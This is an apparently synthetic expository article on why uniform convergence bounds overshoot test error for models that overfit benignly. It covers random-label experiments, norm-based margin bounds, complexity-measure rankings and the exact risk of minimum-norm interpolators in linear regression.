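# Benign overfitting and the gap between uniform convergence bounds and test error

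## What does a generalisation bound promise?

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly, including the noise, but still predicts new data about as well as any model could. Uniform convergence has been the standard way to guarantee good prediction since around 1970, when Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the groundwork. It limits how much a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. For models that overfit benignly, this method often gives a limit that is far above the true error, or so high that it is uninformative.

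Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, illustrates prediction from examples with forest fires. The input x is a list of measurements of a region, and the label y is the number of hectares that burnt there in a year. A predictor h is any rule that turns x into a guess at y, and a loss function scores the guess. Squared loss is (h(x) − y)². Zero-one loss, the usual choice for classification, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

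The *risk* of h, or test error, is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution as the training data. We cannot compute the risk because the distribution is unknown, but we can compute the *training error*, which is the average loss on the n training examples. The *generalisation gap* is the risk minus the training error, and a generalisation bound is a limit on that gap that holds with high probability.

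The *hypothesis class* is the set of predictors that training chooses from, such as all linear rules on 50 measurements or all settings of the weights in a particular neural network. The *Bayes risk* is the lowest risk that any predictor can reach, whether or not it is in the class. It is rarely zero, since two regions with identical measurements can burn differently. With squared loss and label noise of variance σ², the Bayes risk is σ². A predictor's *excess risk* is its risk minus the Bayes risk.

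### One predictor, then many

Start with a single predictor that someone fixed before looking at the data. Its losses on n independent examples are n independent draws of one random quantity whose mean is the risk, so the problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality covers it. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the average loss differs from the risk by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

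|risk − average loss| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014. So if a classifier errs on 3% of 10,000 held-out examples, its true error rate is between 1.6% and 4.4% with 95% confidence. The width of this interval does not depend on how many parameters the classifier has.

The same calculation is invalid on the training data, because Hoeffding's inequality needs a predictor that does not depend on the sample, and training makes the predictor depend on it. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares training to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are thousands of poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be picked. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) treats the Hoeffding rule as only a diagnostic in its simulations when the same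 sample is used for both fitting and evaluation, because the rule is not automatically a guarantee in that case.

Seldin also gives a more extreme case, in which a university has 2n students and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The class of rules contains every possible assignment of answers to ID numbers, so some rule correctly labels all n students in a sample and has zero training error. At least half of the university's students are outside the sample, and the rule does no better than guessing on them, so its risk is at least 1/4.

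The classical repair is to demand a small gap for every predictor in the class at once. Whichever one training picks, the guarantee covers it. This is the sense of "uniform", and a *uniform convergence bound* is any bound of this kind. For a finite class H with |H| members the derivation takes one more step. Each predictor has a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²) of meeting a misleading sample. The probability that at least one of them does is no more than the sum of these (the union bound), which is 2|H|·exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to δ again, and with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

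|risk − training error| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound is *two-sided* because it limits the absolute difference between the risk and the training error. A one-sided bound limits only how far the risk exceeds the training error. Here, the one-sided version would differ only in having ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ).

The term ln|H| accounts for searching the class, and it adds little to the bound when the list of candidates is short. Choosing the best of 100 models on 10,000 held-out examples raises the 0.014 to 0.020, and choosing the best of a million raises it to 0.030. The term is much larger for neural networks. A modest network might have a million 16-bit parameters and 60,000 training examples. Each parameter has up to 2¹⁶ possible values, so the class has up to 2 to the power 16,000,000 members. Then ln|H| is about 11.1 million, and the bound is √(11.1 million / 120,000), or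 about 9.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is no better than what was known without any data. Bringing it down to 1 would take about 5.5 million training examples, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 550 million.

The bound is still true. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a uniform bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. Part of the looseness comes from how many cases the theorem has to cover. By the definition in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a generalisation bound has to hold for every distribution of the data, every sample size and every confidence level. A uniform bound also has to hold for every predictor in the class, including those that no training procedure would return. The value of 9.6 therefore shows only that counting networks cannot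 guarantee that the network predicts well, not that it predicts badly.

A small gap between training error and risk does not mean that the risk is low. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that uniform convergence can rule out overfitting but not underfitting, where the training error itself is high. Their toy example uses arithmetic modulo 19. Three observations, f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, fit both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, but at x = 0 the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9. The linear rules form a class of 361 functions, and so do the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², so both classes have the same bound. Ebtekar and colleagues built the second class after looking at the observations, which voids the guarantee, but anyone who had fixed it beforehand would have had the same guarantee as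 for the linear rules.

### Infinite classes

Most classes in use are infinite, because weights are real numbers, and for them ln|H| is infinite too. Two quantities commonly take its place.

The first, the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), comes from counting the distinct ways a class of classifiers can label a finite sample, instead of counting the classifiers themselves. Many classifiers give the sample the same labels, and the sample gives no reason to choose among them. For example, classifiers that split the plane by a line through the origin can label two points in all 4 ways, but three points in at most 6 of the 8 ways. A class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them, and its VC dimension v is the size of the largest set it shatters. This is 2 for lines through the origin in the plane, and d + 1 for linear classifiers on d measurements whose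 boundaries need not pass through the origin.

Once n exceeds v, the number of patterns stops doubling with each new point and grows only polynomially, to at most nᵛ + 1. The proof of the bound compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of equal size, which leaves only the patterns on 2n points to worry about, and then applies the union bound to those. In Seldin's version the gap is at most

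√( 8·ln( 2((2n)ᵛ + 1)/δ ) / n ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound for a linear classifier is 0.30 if it uses 10 measurements per example and 2.8 if it uses 1,000. The second bound is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

According to *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021), the VC dimension of networks of piecewise linear units can be as large as roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers. A useful bound based on VC dimension therefore needs many more examples than parameters, but many networks that predict well have more parameters than examples. The parameter count is also an unreliable proxy for the VC dimension, since classifiers that output the sign of sin(wx) have infinite VC dimension with only one adjustable parameter, w.

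The other quantity, *Rademacher complexity*, measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each training input and record the results as ε₁, …, εₙ, each +1 or −1. Find the predictor in the class whose outputs correlate best with the tosses, and average that best correlation over many rounds of tossing:

R = E sup over h of | (1/n) Σ εᵢ h(xᵢ) |.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition that if a class cannot fit random noise, its performance on the training data is a reliable sign of its true performance. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, the expected value of the largest gap between training and true loss in the class is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, and at least half that complexity minus a term of order 1/√n. Rademacher complexity therefore measures the worst gap in the class correctly up to constants.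 A class of classifiers that can match every sequence of random signs has complexity 1, so its bound is vacuous.

Unlike a parameter count, Rademacher complexity takes account of how large the weights are. A *norm ball* is the class of all predictors whose parameter norm is below a given radius; here, the linear predictors w·x whose weight vector w has Euclidean length at most B. Suppose every input has length at most r. For given coin tosses, the best w in the ball points along the vector Σ εᵢxᵢ and has the full length B, so the correlation is B/n times the length of that sum. The sum is a random walk of n steps, none longer than r, and such a walk ends on average no more than r√n from where it began. Hence

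R ≤ B·r / √n.

The formula does not include the number of weights. With B = 5, r = 1 and n = 10,000, the value is 0.05 whether the predictor has ten weights or ten billion. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) extends the calculation to other norms and adds a lower bound that is tight in its dependence on sample size and dimension, so a better calculation of the same quantity would improve the result little. Going from predictions to losses multiplies the value by a further constant, provided that the loss cannot change much faster than the prediction. Squared loss meets that condition only if predictions and labels stay within a fixed range.

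### Fitting the noise

An *interpolator* is a predictor with zero training error. If the labels are noisy, it has reproduced the noise as well. In linear regression, let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, each with d measurements, and let y be the vector of labels. When d is larger than n and no row of X is a combination of the others, infinitely many weight vectors w satisfy Xw = y. The shortest of them is the *minimum-norm interpolator*,

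ŵ = X′(XX′)⁻¹y,

where X′ is the transpose of X. A tiny case shows the choice involved. Suppose there is one training example, with x = (3, 4) and y = 10. The weights (1.2, 1.6) fit it exactly, and so do (10/3, 0). The formula gives the first pair, which has length 2 against 3.3 for the second. On a new input (0, 1) the two predict 1.6 and 0, though both have a training error of zero. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, so it is also what an ordinary training run would find.

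Textbooks warn against fitting noise, with good reason. Sutherland fits polynomials of rising degree to noisy points around a cubic curve. As the degree goes from 3 to 9 to 14, the training error falls from 0.23 to 0.07 to 0.00, while the test error rises from 0.34 to 3.08 to 778,473.

Yet some interpolators predict well. Bartlett and colleagues describe this as one of the main surprises of deep learning: networks can fit noisy data almost perfectly and still be accurate on new data. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) ask why networks that can memorise random data generalise on real data of the same size. Overfitting is *benign* if an interpolator of noisy data has excess risk that tends to zero as the sample grows. Any predictor whose excess risk tends to zero is *consistent*, whether or not it interpolates.

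The classical argument can handle interpolation when the labels have no noise. If some linear rule of norm B predicts them perfectly, the minimum-norm interpolator has norm at most B, and the bound B·r/√n shrinks as n grows. With noisy labels, no fixed linear rule predicts them perfectly, so the norm needed to interpolate can grow with n.

When the labels have noise variance σ², an interpolator has zero training error but a risk of at least σ². The gap is therefore at least σ² however large the sample, and no valid bound on it can tend to zero. To show that the overfitting is benign, the bound must be almost exactly σ², since a bound of 2σ² would also allow a predictor with twice the unavoidable error. The classical bounds have constant factors of two or more, which mattered little when the gap itself tended to zero.

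## How far above the test error do the bounds sit in trained networks?

A bound that covers every function a network can express gets looser as the network can express more. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much standard networks can express by training them on meaningless labels. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random class. A picture then carries no information about its label, so every classifier has a risk of 90%. They kept the training settings the same and used no regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, in the runs below.

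| Network | Weights | True labels: training error / test error | Random labels: training error / test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 0% / 14.3% | 0% / 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 0% / 23.9% | 0.2% / 90.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 0% / 47.6% | 0% / 89.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 0% / 49.5% | 0.7% / 89.4% |

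The result was similar on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached a training error of 4.8% on random labels, with a test error of 99.9%. With the true labels, its training error was 0.5% and its test error was 40.2%.

A bound that depends only on the architecture and the sample size, such as the VC bound, has the same value for the small Inception network whichever labels the network trains on. With random labels, the gap between training and test error is 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least 90 points even for the true labels, where the gap was 14. Rademacher complexity also depends on the inputs, but not on the labels, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum of 1 for such networks.

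Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d measurements each. Their construction orders the inputs by projecting them onto a line, and gives each input a hidden unit that switches on just before it. Choosing the output weights in that order then fits every label, because each new unit corrects the prediction at its own input without changing the earlier ones. For 50,000 pictures of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of what any network in the table has.

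Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the labels randomised. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the proportion of random labels increased. The networks had memorised the noise but still learned from the correct labels.

All this concerns the full class of networks, but training on real data might reach only a small part of it, such as a norm ball of modest radius. Uniform convergence over that part might give a useful bound.

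### Noise and the norm of kernel machines

*To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) examined this possibility for kernel machines, whose norm is easy to compute. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x). The Gaussian kernel, for example, sets the similarity of x and z to exp(−‖x − z‖²/2s²), where s is a chosen width. Such a machine is equivalent to linear regression on infinitely many features, so it has a minimum-norm interpolator, and the norm-ball bound B·r/√n from the previous section applies, with r = 1 for the Gaussian kernel.

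Their theorem concerns noisy labels and smooth kernels such as the Gaussian. With high probability, every function that fits the training labels by some fixed margin has a norm above

A·exp(B·n^(1/d)),

where d is the number of measurements per input and A and B are positive constants (this B is not the radius of the norm ball). The proof turns uniform convergence around. A ball of radius R in this function space has a capacity of at most the order of (ln R)ᵈ, where capacity means the fat-shattering dimension, a relative of the VC dimension for real-valued predictors. Uniform convergence then limits the gap to about the square root of capacity over n, plus a small constant. A function that fits noisy labels has a gap that the noise keeps above some fixed value. The capacity must therefore grow in proportion to n, which forces R to grow as the theorem states. Any bound that is proportional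 to a power of the norm, divided by a power of n, eventually goes to infinity.

With d = 50, n^(1/d) is 1.20 for ten thousand examples and only 1.32 for a million, so the theorem implies little about samples of practical size, where the experiments are more informative. In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues generated inputs with 50 measurements, the first of which separates two classes almost perfectly. Adding 1% label noise raised the norm of the fitted classifiers more than tenfold, yet their test error was only about 1%, close to the lowest possible. In a second version, the classes overlapped, with a Bayes risk of about 15.9% before any added noise. The added noise hardly changed the norm in this version, and the interpolating classifier stayed within 5% of the best possible accuracy.

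The same pattern appeared in real data. A little noise greatly increased the norm on MNIST, a set of clearly legible handwritten digits, but barely changed it on TIMIT, a set of speech sounds that are already hard to classify. On both, accuracy declined about as much as it would for an optimal classifier.

How easily a method fits noise was also a poor guide to its accuracy. Gaussian kernels needed 873 passes through MNIST to fit random labels and 20 to fit the true ones. Laplacian kernels, which are less smooth, needed 7 and 4. The two kernels still had similar test errors, with and without added noise.

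Zhang and colleagues had already found a case where the predictor with the larger norm had the lower test error. Their minimum-norm kernel interpolator for MNIST had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with wavelet filters, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%.

### Bounds computed from the trained weights

For deep networks, theorists responded to the random-label experiment with bounds whose value depends on the weights that training finds. Such a bound can be low for a network trained on true labels and high for the same architecture trained on random ones. These bounds combine several quantities:

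- The *margin* on an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.
- The *spectral norm* of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the product of these norms limits how fast the output can change with the input.
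- The *distance from initialisation* is the length of the difference between the trained weights and the random weights at the start of training.

For a network with D layers of H units, weight matrices W₁, …, W_D and starting weights Z₁, …, Z_D, the general form, without logarithmic factors, is

risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + c · [ r·D·√H / (γ·√n) ] · ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_D‖ · Δ.

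Here ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, r is the greatest length of an input and c is a constant. The distance term Δ differs between versions. In *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) it is

Δ = √( Σ ‖W_k − Z_k‖_F² / ‖W_k‖² ),

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measure the distance with another norm, which removes the explicit factor D·√H. Their theorem holds for every network and every γ at once, so it is still a uniform convergence bound, although its value varies from network to network.

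*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound using the margin without the weight norms would not be valid, because anyone could lower it by rescaling the weights. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten and changes no prediction. If the bound includes the norms, their product also grows tenfold and cancels the increase in the margin.

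In a rough calculation with five layers of 1,024 units, 60,000 examples, inputs of length at most 10 and γ = 10, the expression in square brackets is 0.65. If each layer had a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms would be 32. With Δ = 1, the second term would then be about 21c, making the bound vacuous unless c is below about 0.05.

The original argument for these bounds relied on comparisons between networks rather than on the bounds' absolute values. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, and found that the product of spectral norms closely followed the generalisation gap. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth. The margins alone looked similar for true and random labels, but once divided by the norms, they were clearly smaller for random labels, as the theory predicts.

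### More data, larger bounds

Test error normally falls as the training set grows, and a bound that explains the test error should fall at a similar rate. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether the new bounds do. They trained fully connected networks of depth five and width 1,024 on MNIST using stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after each training example. They stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With γ = 10, the first term of the bound is therefore at most 0.01, and the rest of the bound comes from the second term.

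The test error fell as n^−0.43, while both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error was 2.7 times smaller and the bounds were at least 4.8 times larger, so the ratio of bound to test error grew by a factor of about 13 or more. The older bounds based on counting parameters are also far too large, but they fall as 1/√n.

The bounds grew because the norms in them grew. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, so dividing by √n still leaves a factor of about n^0.5. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, but it contributes less than that to the bound because Δ divides each layer's distance by its spectral norm, which also grows. Nagarajan and Kolter added no label noise, so the noise that drives up the norm of kernel machines can't be the whole explanation.

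Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether a ball centred somewhere other than the starting weights could be smaller. They trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on independent samples, and the distance between the two trained networks also grew with n, at a similar rate. The same happened when the two networks saw the same examples in a different order. Yet all the networks on the straight line between two such solutions had the same test error as the solutions. Training seems to move the weights a long way in directions that hardly affect the network's predictions, and all of this movement adds to the norms.

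A larger γ doesn't rescue the bounds either. With γ at the median margin, the first term rises to 0.5, which already gives up on half of the accuracy, and the second term still grows as n^0.48. Changing the width to 128 or 2,000 gave growth of n^0.94 and n^0.79. Other changes helped more:

| Setting | Bounds change as | Test error changes as | Growth in their ratio for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
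| Depth five, batches of 1 | n^0.68 | n^−0.43 | 13-fold |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.07 | n^−0.35 | 1.9-fold |
| Depth five, batches of 32 | n^−0.23 | n^−0.44 | 1.6-fold |

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the bounds behave better with larger batches, and few people train with batches of one. The finding that bounds rise with more data is therefore partly due to an unusual setting. The finding that the bounds fall more slowly than the test error, or not at all, is more robust because it holds in every row of the table. The bounds also fail to reflect how batch size affects test error. With 16,384 training examples, larger batches lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error rose slightly.

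Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the gap between the bounds and the test error to uniform convergence itself. They prove that every two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous in some constructed examples.

### Ranking networks

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, since it would indicate which changes to a network improve prediction. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well more than 40 complexity measures ranked networks. Some measures were bounds, often without their constants, and others were quantities that had seemed to correlate with good prediction. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate, with three values each, which gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset of house numbers (SVHN)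 brought the total to over 10,000. They trained the networks to the same low training loss so that differences in fit would not reveal which networks predicted better.

The score for each measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure puts the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps, −1 if it reverses the order, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The spectral bound scored −0.537, so it ranked only about 23% of pairs of networks correctly. This was mainly because deeper networks had smaller gaps but higher bounds. Distance from initialisation scored −0.263 and the number of weights scored −0.175.

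The *path norm* did better, at 0.373. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. Measures of *sharpness*, which is how easily small changes to the weights spoil the fit to the training data, did best. One version reached 0.484, which means it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a measure that captured only depth and guessed otherwise would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also averaged the scores over groups of networks that differed in a single choice. On that average, the depth-only measure scores 0.11, the path norm 0.311 and the best sharpness measure 0.516.

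Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* against judging measures by their average performance, because a theory of generalisation should hold across all the conditions it claims to cover, and a good average can hide conditions in which it always fails. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one choice, with ten networks per setting, and recorded how often each of 24 measures correctly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink. Across 1.6 million evaluations, every measure was wrong every time on at least one comparison.

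The detailed results are more favorable to the measures and qualify the MNIST result. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. The exceptions, such as some products of Frobenius norms, failed mostly in shallow, narrow networks. All the measures had trouble predicting the effect of depth. The effect of width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a change in the gap that stood out from random variation. Dziugaite and colleagues also found that norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did.

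More recent measurements cast doubt on that last strength. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, which is much deeper than the networks used on MNIST. Their training sets ranged from 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When Adam's learning rate was reduced tenfold, the path norm began above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error barely differed between the three set-ups.

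This is partly because many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output nearly independent of the overall scale of the weights. Zhang and Louis prove that, for a fully scale-invariant network, two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights in one grow exponentially larger. A measure based on the raw size of those weights then grows without limit.

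The optimiser influences which solution training finds, so a good measure should arguably depend on it. Zhang and Louis accept this where the predictions change, but they object to large changes in the measure when the test error stays the same.

They found the opposite fault in a widely used measure from PAC-Bayes theory, which concerns randomly perturbed networks. This measure was less sensitive to the training settings, but its values were nearly the same on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors on the three datasets clearly differed. The most stable measure in their tests was based on the parameter count, which does not depend on the optimiser or the learning rate. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the parameter count ranked more pairs of networks wrongly than correctly.

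## Why can extra parameters lower the test error?

No formula gives the risk of a trained deep network, so the comparisons of complexity measures had to rely on experiments. Linear regression with random inputs has such a formula, even for interpolators. The formula separates two effects of extra parameters. The fit recovers less of the signal, but the noise in the labels adds less to the risk.

### Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm interpolator

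Let the n rows of X again be the training inputs, now with p features each, where p is larger than n. Gradient descent on squared loss repeats the update

w ← w + t·X′(y − Xw),

where t is the step size. The entries of y − Xw are the current errors on the training examples, so each update adds to w a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its error. Weights that start at zero therefore always have the form w = X′a, a combination of the training inputs with n coefficients a. If t is small enough, the training errors shrink to zero, which means that XX′a = y. When no training input is a combination of the others, the only solution is a = (XX′)⁻¹y, so gradient descent ends at ŵ = X′(XX′)⁻¹y, the minimum-norm interpolator from the first section. Any other interpolator equals ŵ + v for some v with Xv = 0. Such a v is at right angles to every training input, and therefore to ŵ, so adding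 it can only make the weights longer.

In the earlier example with the single input (3, 4) and label 10, every update moves the weights along (3, 4). If the weights start at zero, they stop at (1.2, 1.6). If they start at (4, −3), which is at right angles to the input, they stop at (5.2, −1.4), which also fits the example but is 2.7 times as long. Gradient descent from zero returns the smallest weights that fit, even though the loss contains no penalty on large weights. This is a case of implicit regularisation.

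### The exact risk for isotropic features

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculate how well this interpolator predicts. In their simplest case the label is x·β plus noise of variance σ², and the features are isotropic, meaning that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Both n and p grow while the ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. The excess risk then tends to

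σ²·γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1, where ordinary least squares applies, and

|β|²·(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1.

The first term of the second formula is the bias, the error that would remain if the labels had no noise. The second term is the variance, the error that comes from fitting the noise. With |β|² = 5 and σ² = 1 the values are:

| γ = p/n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared norm of ŵ |
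|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The bias rises with γ because ŵ is a combination of n training inputs, which span only n of the p dimensions. Without noise, the fit recovers the part of β that lies in this span and misses the rest. The span is randomly oriented, so on average it contains a share n/p = 1/γ of |β|², and the fit misses the remaining 1 − 1/γ.

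The variance peaks at γ = 1 because there is then almost no choice of weights that fit the training data. Suppose the true label is 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and noise turns the second label into 1.2. Only the weights (1, 2) fit both examples, since a difference of 0.1 in the second feature has to account for a difference of 0.2 in the labels. If the second feature is irrelevant, the true label of a new input (1, 1) is also 1, but these weights predict 3. Now suppose we add a useless third feature that happens to be 0.5 for the first example and −0.5 for the second. The minimum-norm interpolator becomes roughly (1.10, 0.07, −0.19), and its prediction for (1, 1, 0.5) is 1.07. The extra feature makes it possible to fit the same noise with much smaller weights.

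In *double descent*, test error falls as a model grows, climbs to a peak near the point where the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and co-authors popularised the term in 2019, although physicists had described the effect thirty years earlier. The isotropic model has the peak and the second descent but not the first, because least squares has no bias when γ is below 1, so extra features only add variance.

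The formula also implies that more training data can increase the excess risk. With 1,100 features, it is about 3.5 for 550 examples, 10.5 for 1,000 and 1.0 for 2,200.

Past the peak, the excess risk falls to about 3.47 at γ = 1.8 and then rises towards 5, the excess risk of always predicting zero. If |β|² is no larger than σ², the interpolator never does better than that.

Overfitting in this model is never benign if there is any signal to learn. At a fixed γ, more data does not change the excess risk. As γ grows, the variance tends to zero, but the bias tends to |β|². *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows that, for Gaussian features, even the best interpolator, chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, has an expected excess risk of σ²·n/(p − 1 − n), which is close to σ²/(γ − 1). Benign overfitting in such a regression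 therefore requires many more features than examples, and the features must have unequal variances for the signal to be learned.

A norm-ball bound improves with γ much less than the falling norm in the last column of the table might suggest, because the inputs get longer as features are added. Their length is about √p, so the quantity B·r/√n from the first section is 4.0 at γ = 1.1, 2.6 at γ = 2 and 2.5 at γ = 10. Between γ = 2 and γ = 10, it falls slightly while the excess risk rises by a third.

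### When the best model has more parameters than examples

The isotropic formula assumes that the regression includes every relevant feature. Hastie and colleagues also study regressions that include only some of them, where the missing features act as additional noise. In their example, the missing share of the signal shrinks as (1 + γ)^−a as the regression gains features. With a = 1 and the same signal and noise as before, the excess risk is above 5 for every γ below 1. Past the peak, it reaches a minimum of about 4.6 near γ = 5.5. The best model has more than five times as many parameters as examples, but its excess risk is only 8% lower than that of always predicting zero.

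Ridge regression does better. It minimises

|y − Xw|² + λ|w|²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and it approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as λ tends to zero. For isotropic features the best penalty is λ = pσ²/|β|². It lowers the excess risk from 10.5 to 2.0 at γ = 1.1, from 3.5 to 3.1 at γ = 2, and from 4.61 to 4.59 at γ = 10. The peak at γ = 1 disappears. In the example with missing features, tuned ridge regression reaches about 4.2 at γ = 1.5, where the interpolator has an excess risk of 9.0. With tuning, there is then no reason to go on to γ = 5.5.

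We can find the right penalty without knowing β or σ². Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each training example from all the others. For isotropic features, Hastie and colleagues prove that the penalty it selects does as well as the best penalty in large samples. Han and Xu (2026) extend this to correlated features in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*. For most signals, the same formula still gives approximately the best penalty, and two common forms of cross-validation find it.

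Extra parameters can lower the test error when the signal lines up with the directions in which the inputs vary most. Hastie and colleagues study this case with a latent-space model, in which the label depends on a few hidden variables and each observed feature is a mixture of those variables plus its own noise. Every extra feature is another noisy measurement of the same hidden variables, so the noise averages out as features are added. In the settings they plot, the risk falls steadily once γ, the ratio of features to training samples, is above 1, and it is lowest as γ tends to infinity. With many features, the best ridge penalty tends to zero even when the labels are noisy.

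Interpolation works best in that model because the noise in the features already acts like a ridge penalty. The noise adds roughly the same amount to the squared length of every training input and almost nothing to the inner products of different inputs. In the formula for ŵ, this amounts to adding a constant to the diagonal of XX′, as a ridge penalty does.

### The signal-plus-junk model

Zhou and colleagues constructed a regression in which this effect becomes exact. Each input has a few signal features of variance 1, which the label depends on, and d_J junk features, which don't affect the label. Each junk feature has variance λ/d_J, so the junk variances add up to λ however many there are. One example has n = 10,000 examples in the training set, 10 signal features and λ = 100. With 100 million junk features, each junk feature then has a variance of one millionth.

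Write X_S and X_J for the signal and junk parts of the training inputs, so that

XX′ = X_S X_S′ + X_J X_J′.

Each diagonal entry of X_J X_J′ is the squared length of one example's junk part. It is a sum of d_J small terms with total mean λ, and it settles at λ as d_J grows. Each entry off the diagonal is the product of two examples' junk parts. Its terms are positive and negative at random, so it has mean zero and a typical size of λ/√d_J, which vanishes. With very many junk features, X_J X_J′ is therefore λ times the identity matrix I, and the signal weights of the minimum-norm interpolator become

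ŵ_S = X_S′(X_S X_S′ + λI)⁻¹y = (X_S′X_S + λI)⁻¹X_S′y.

This is the ridge regression solution on the signal features alone, with penalty λ. A new input's junk part is almost at right angles to the junk part of every training example, so the junk weights contribute almost nothing to its prediction. On a training example, the junk weights contribute exactly the difference between the label and the ridge regression prediction. Because the junk part is nearly unique to each example, the interpolator can use it to fit that example's noise with almost no effect on other predictions.

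With 10,000 examples, X_S′X_S is close to 10,000 times the identity, so the signal coefficients are about 10,000/10,100 of their ordinary least squares values, a shrinkage of 1%. If |β|² = 5 and σ² = 1, the shrinkage adds 0.0005 to the excess risk and the noise in the ten signal coefficients adds 0.0010. The total is 0.0015, compared with 0.0010 for ridge regression on the signal features with the best penalty, which is 2. Fitting every noisy label therefore adds almost nothing to the interpolator's test error. Using a finite number d_J of junk features adds roughly σ²·n/d_J to the excess risk, which is 0.0001 for a hundred million features and 0.01 for a million.

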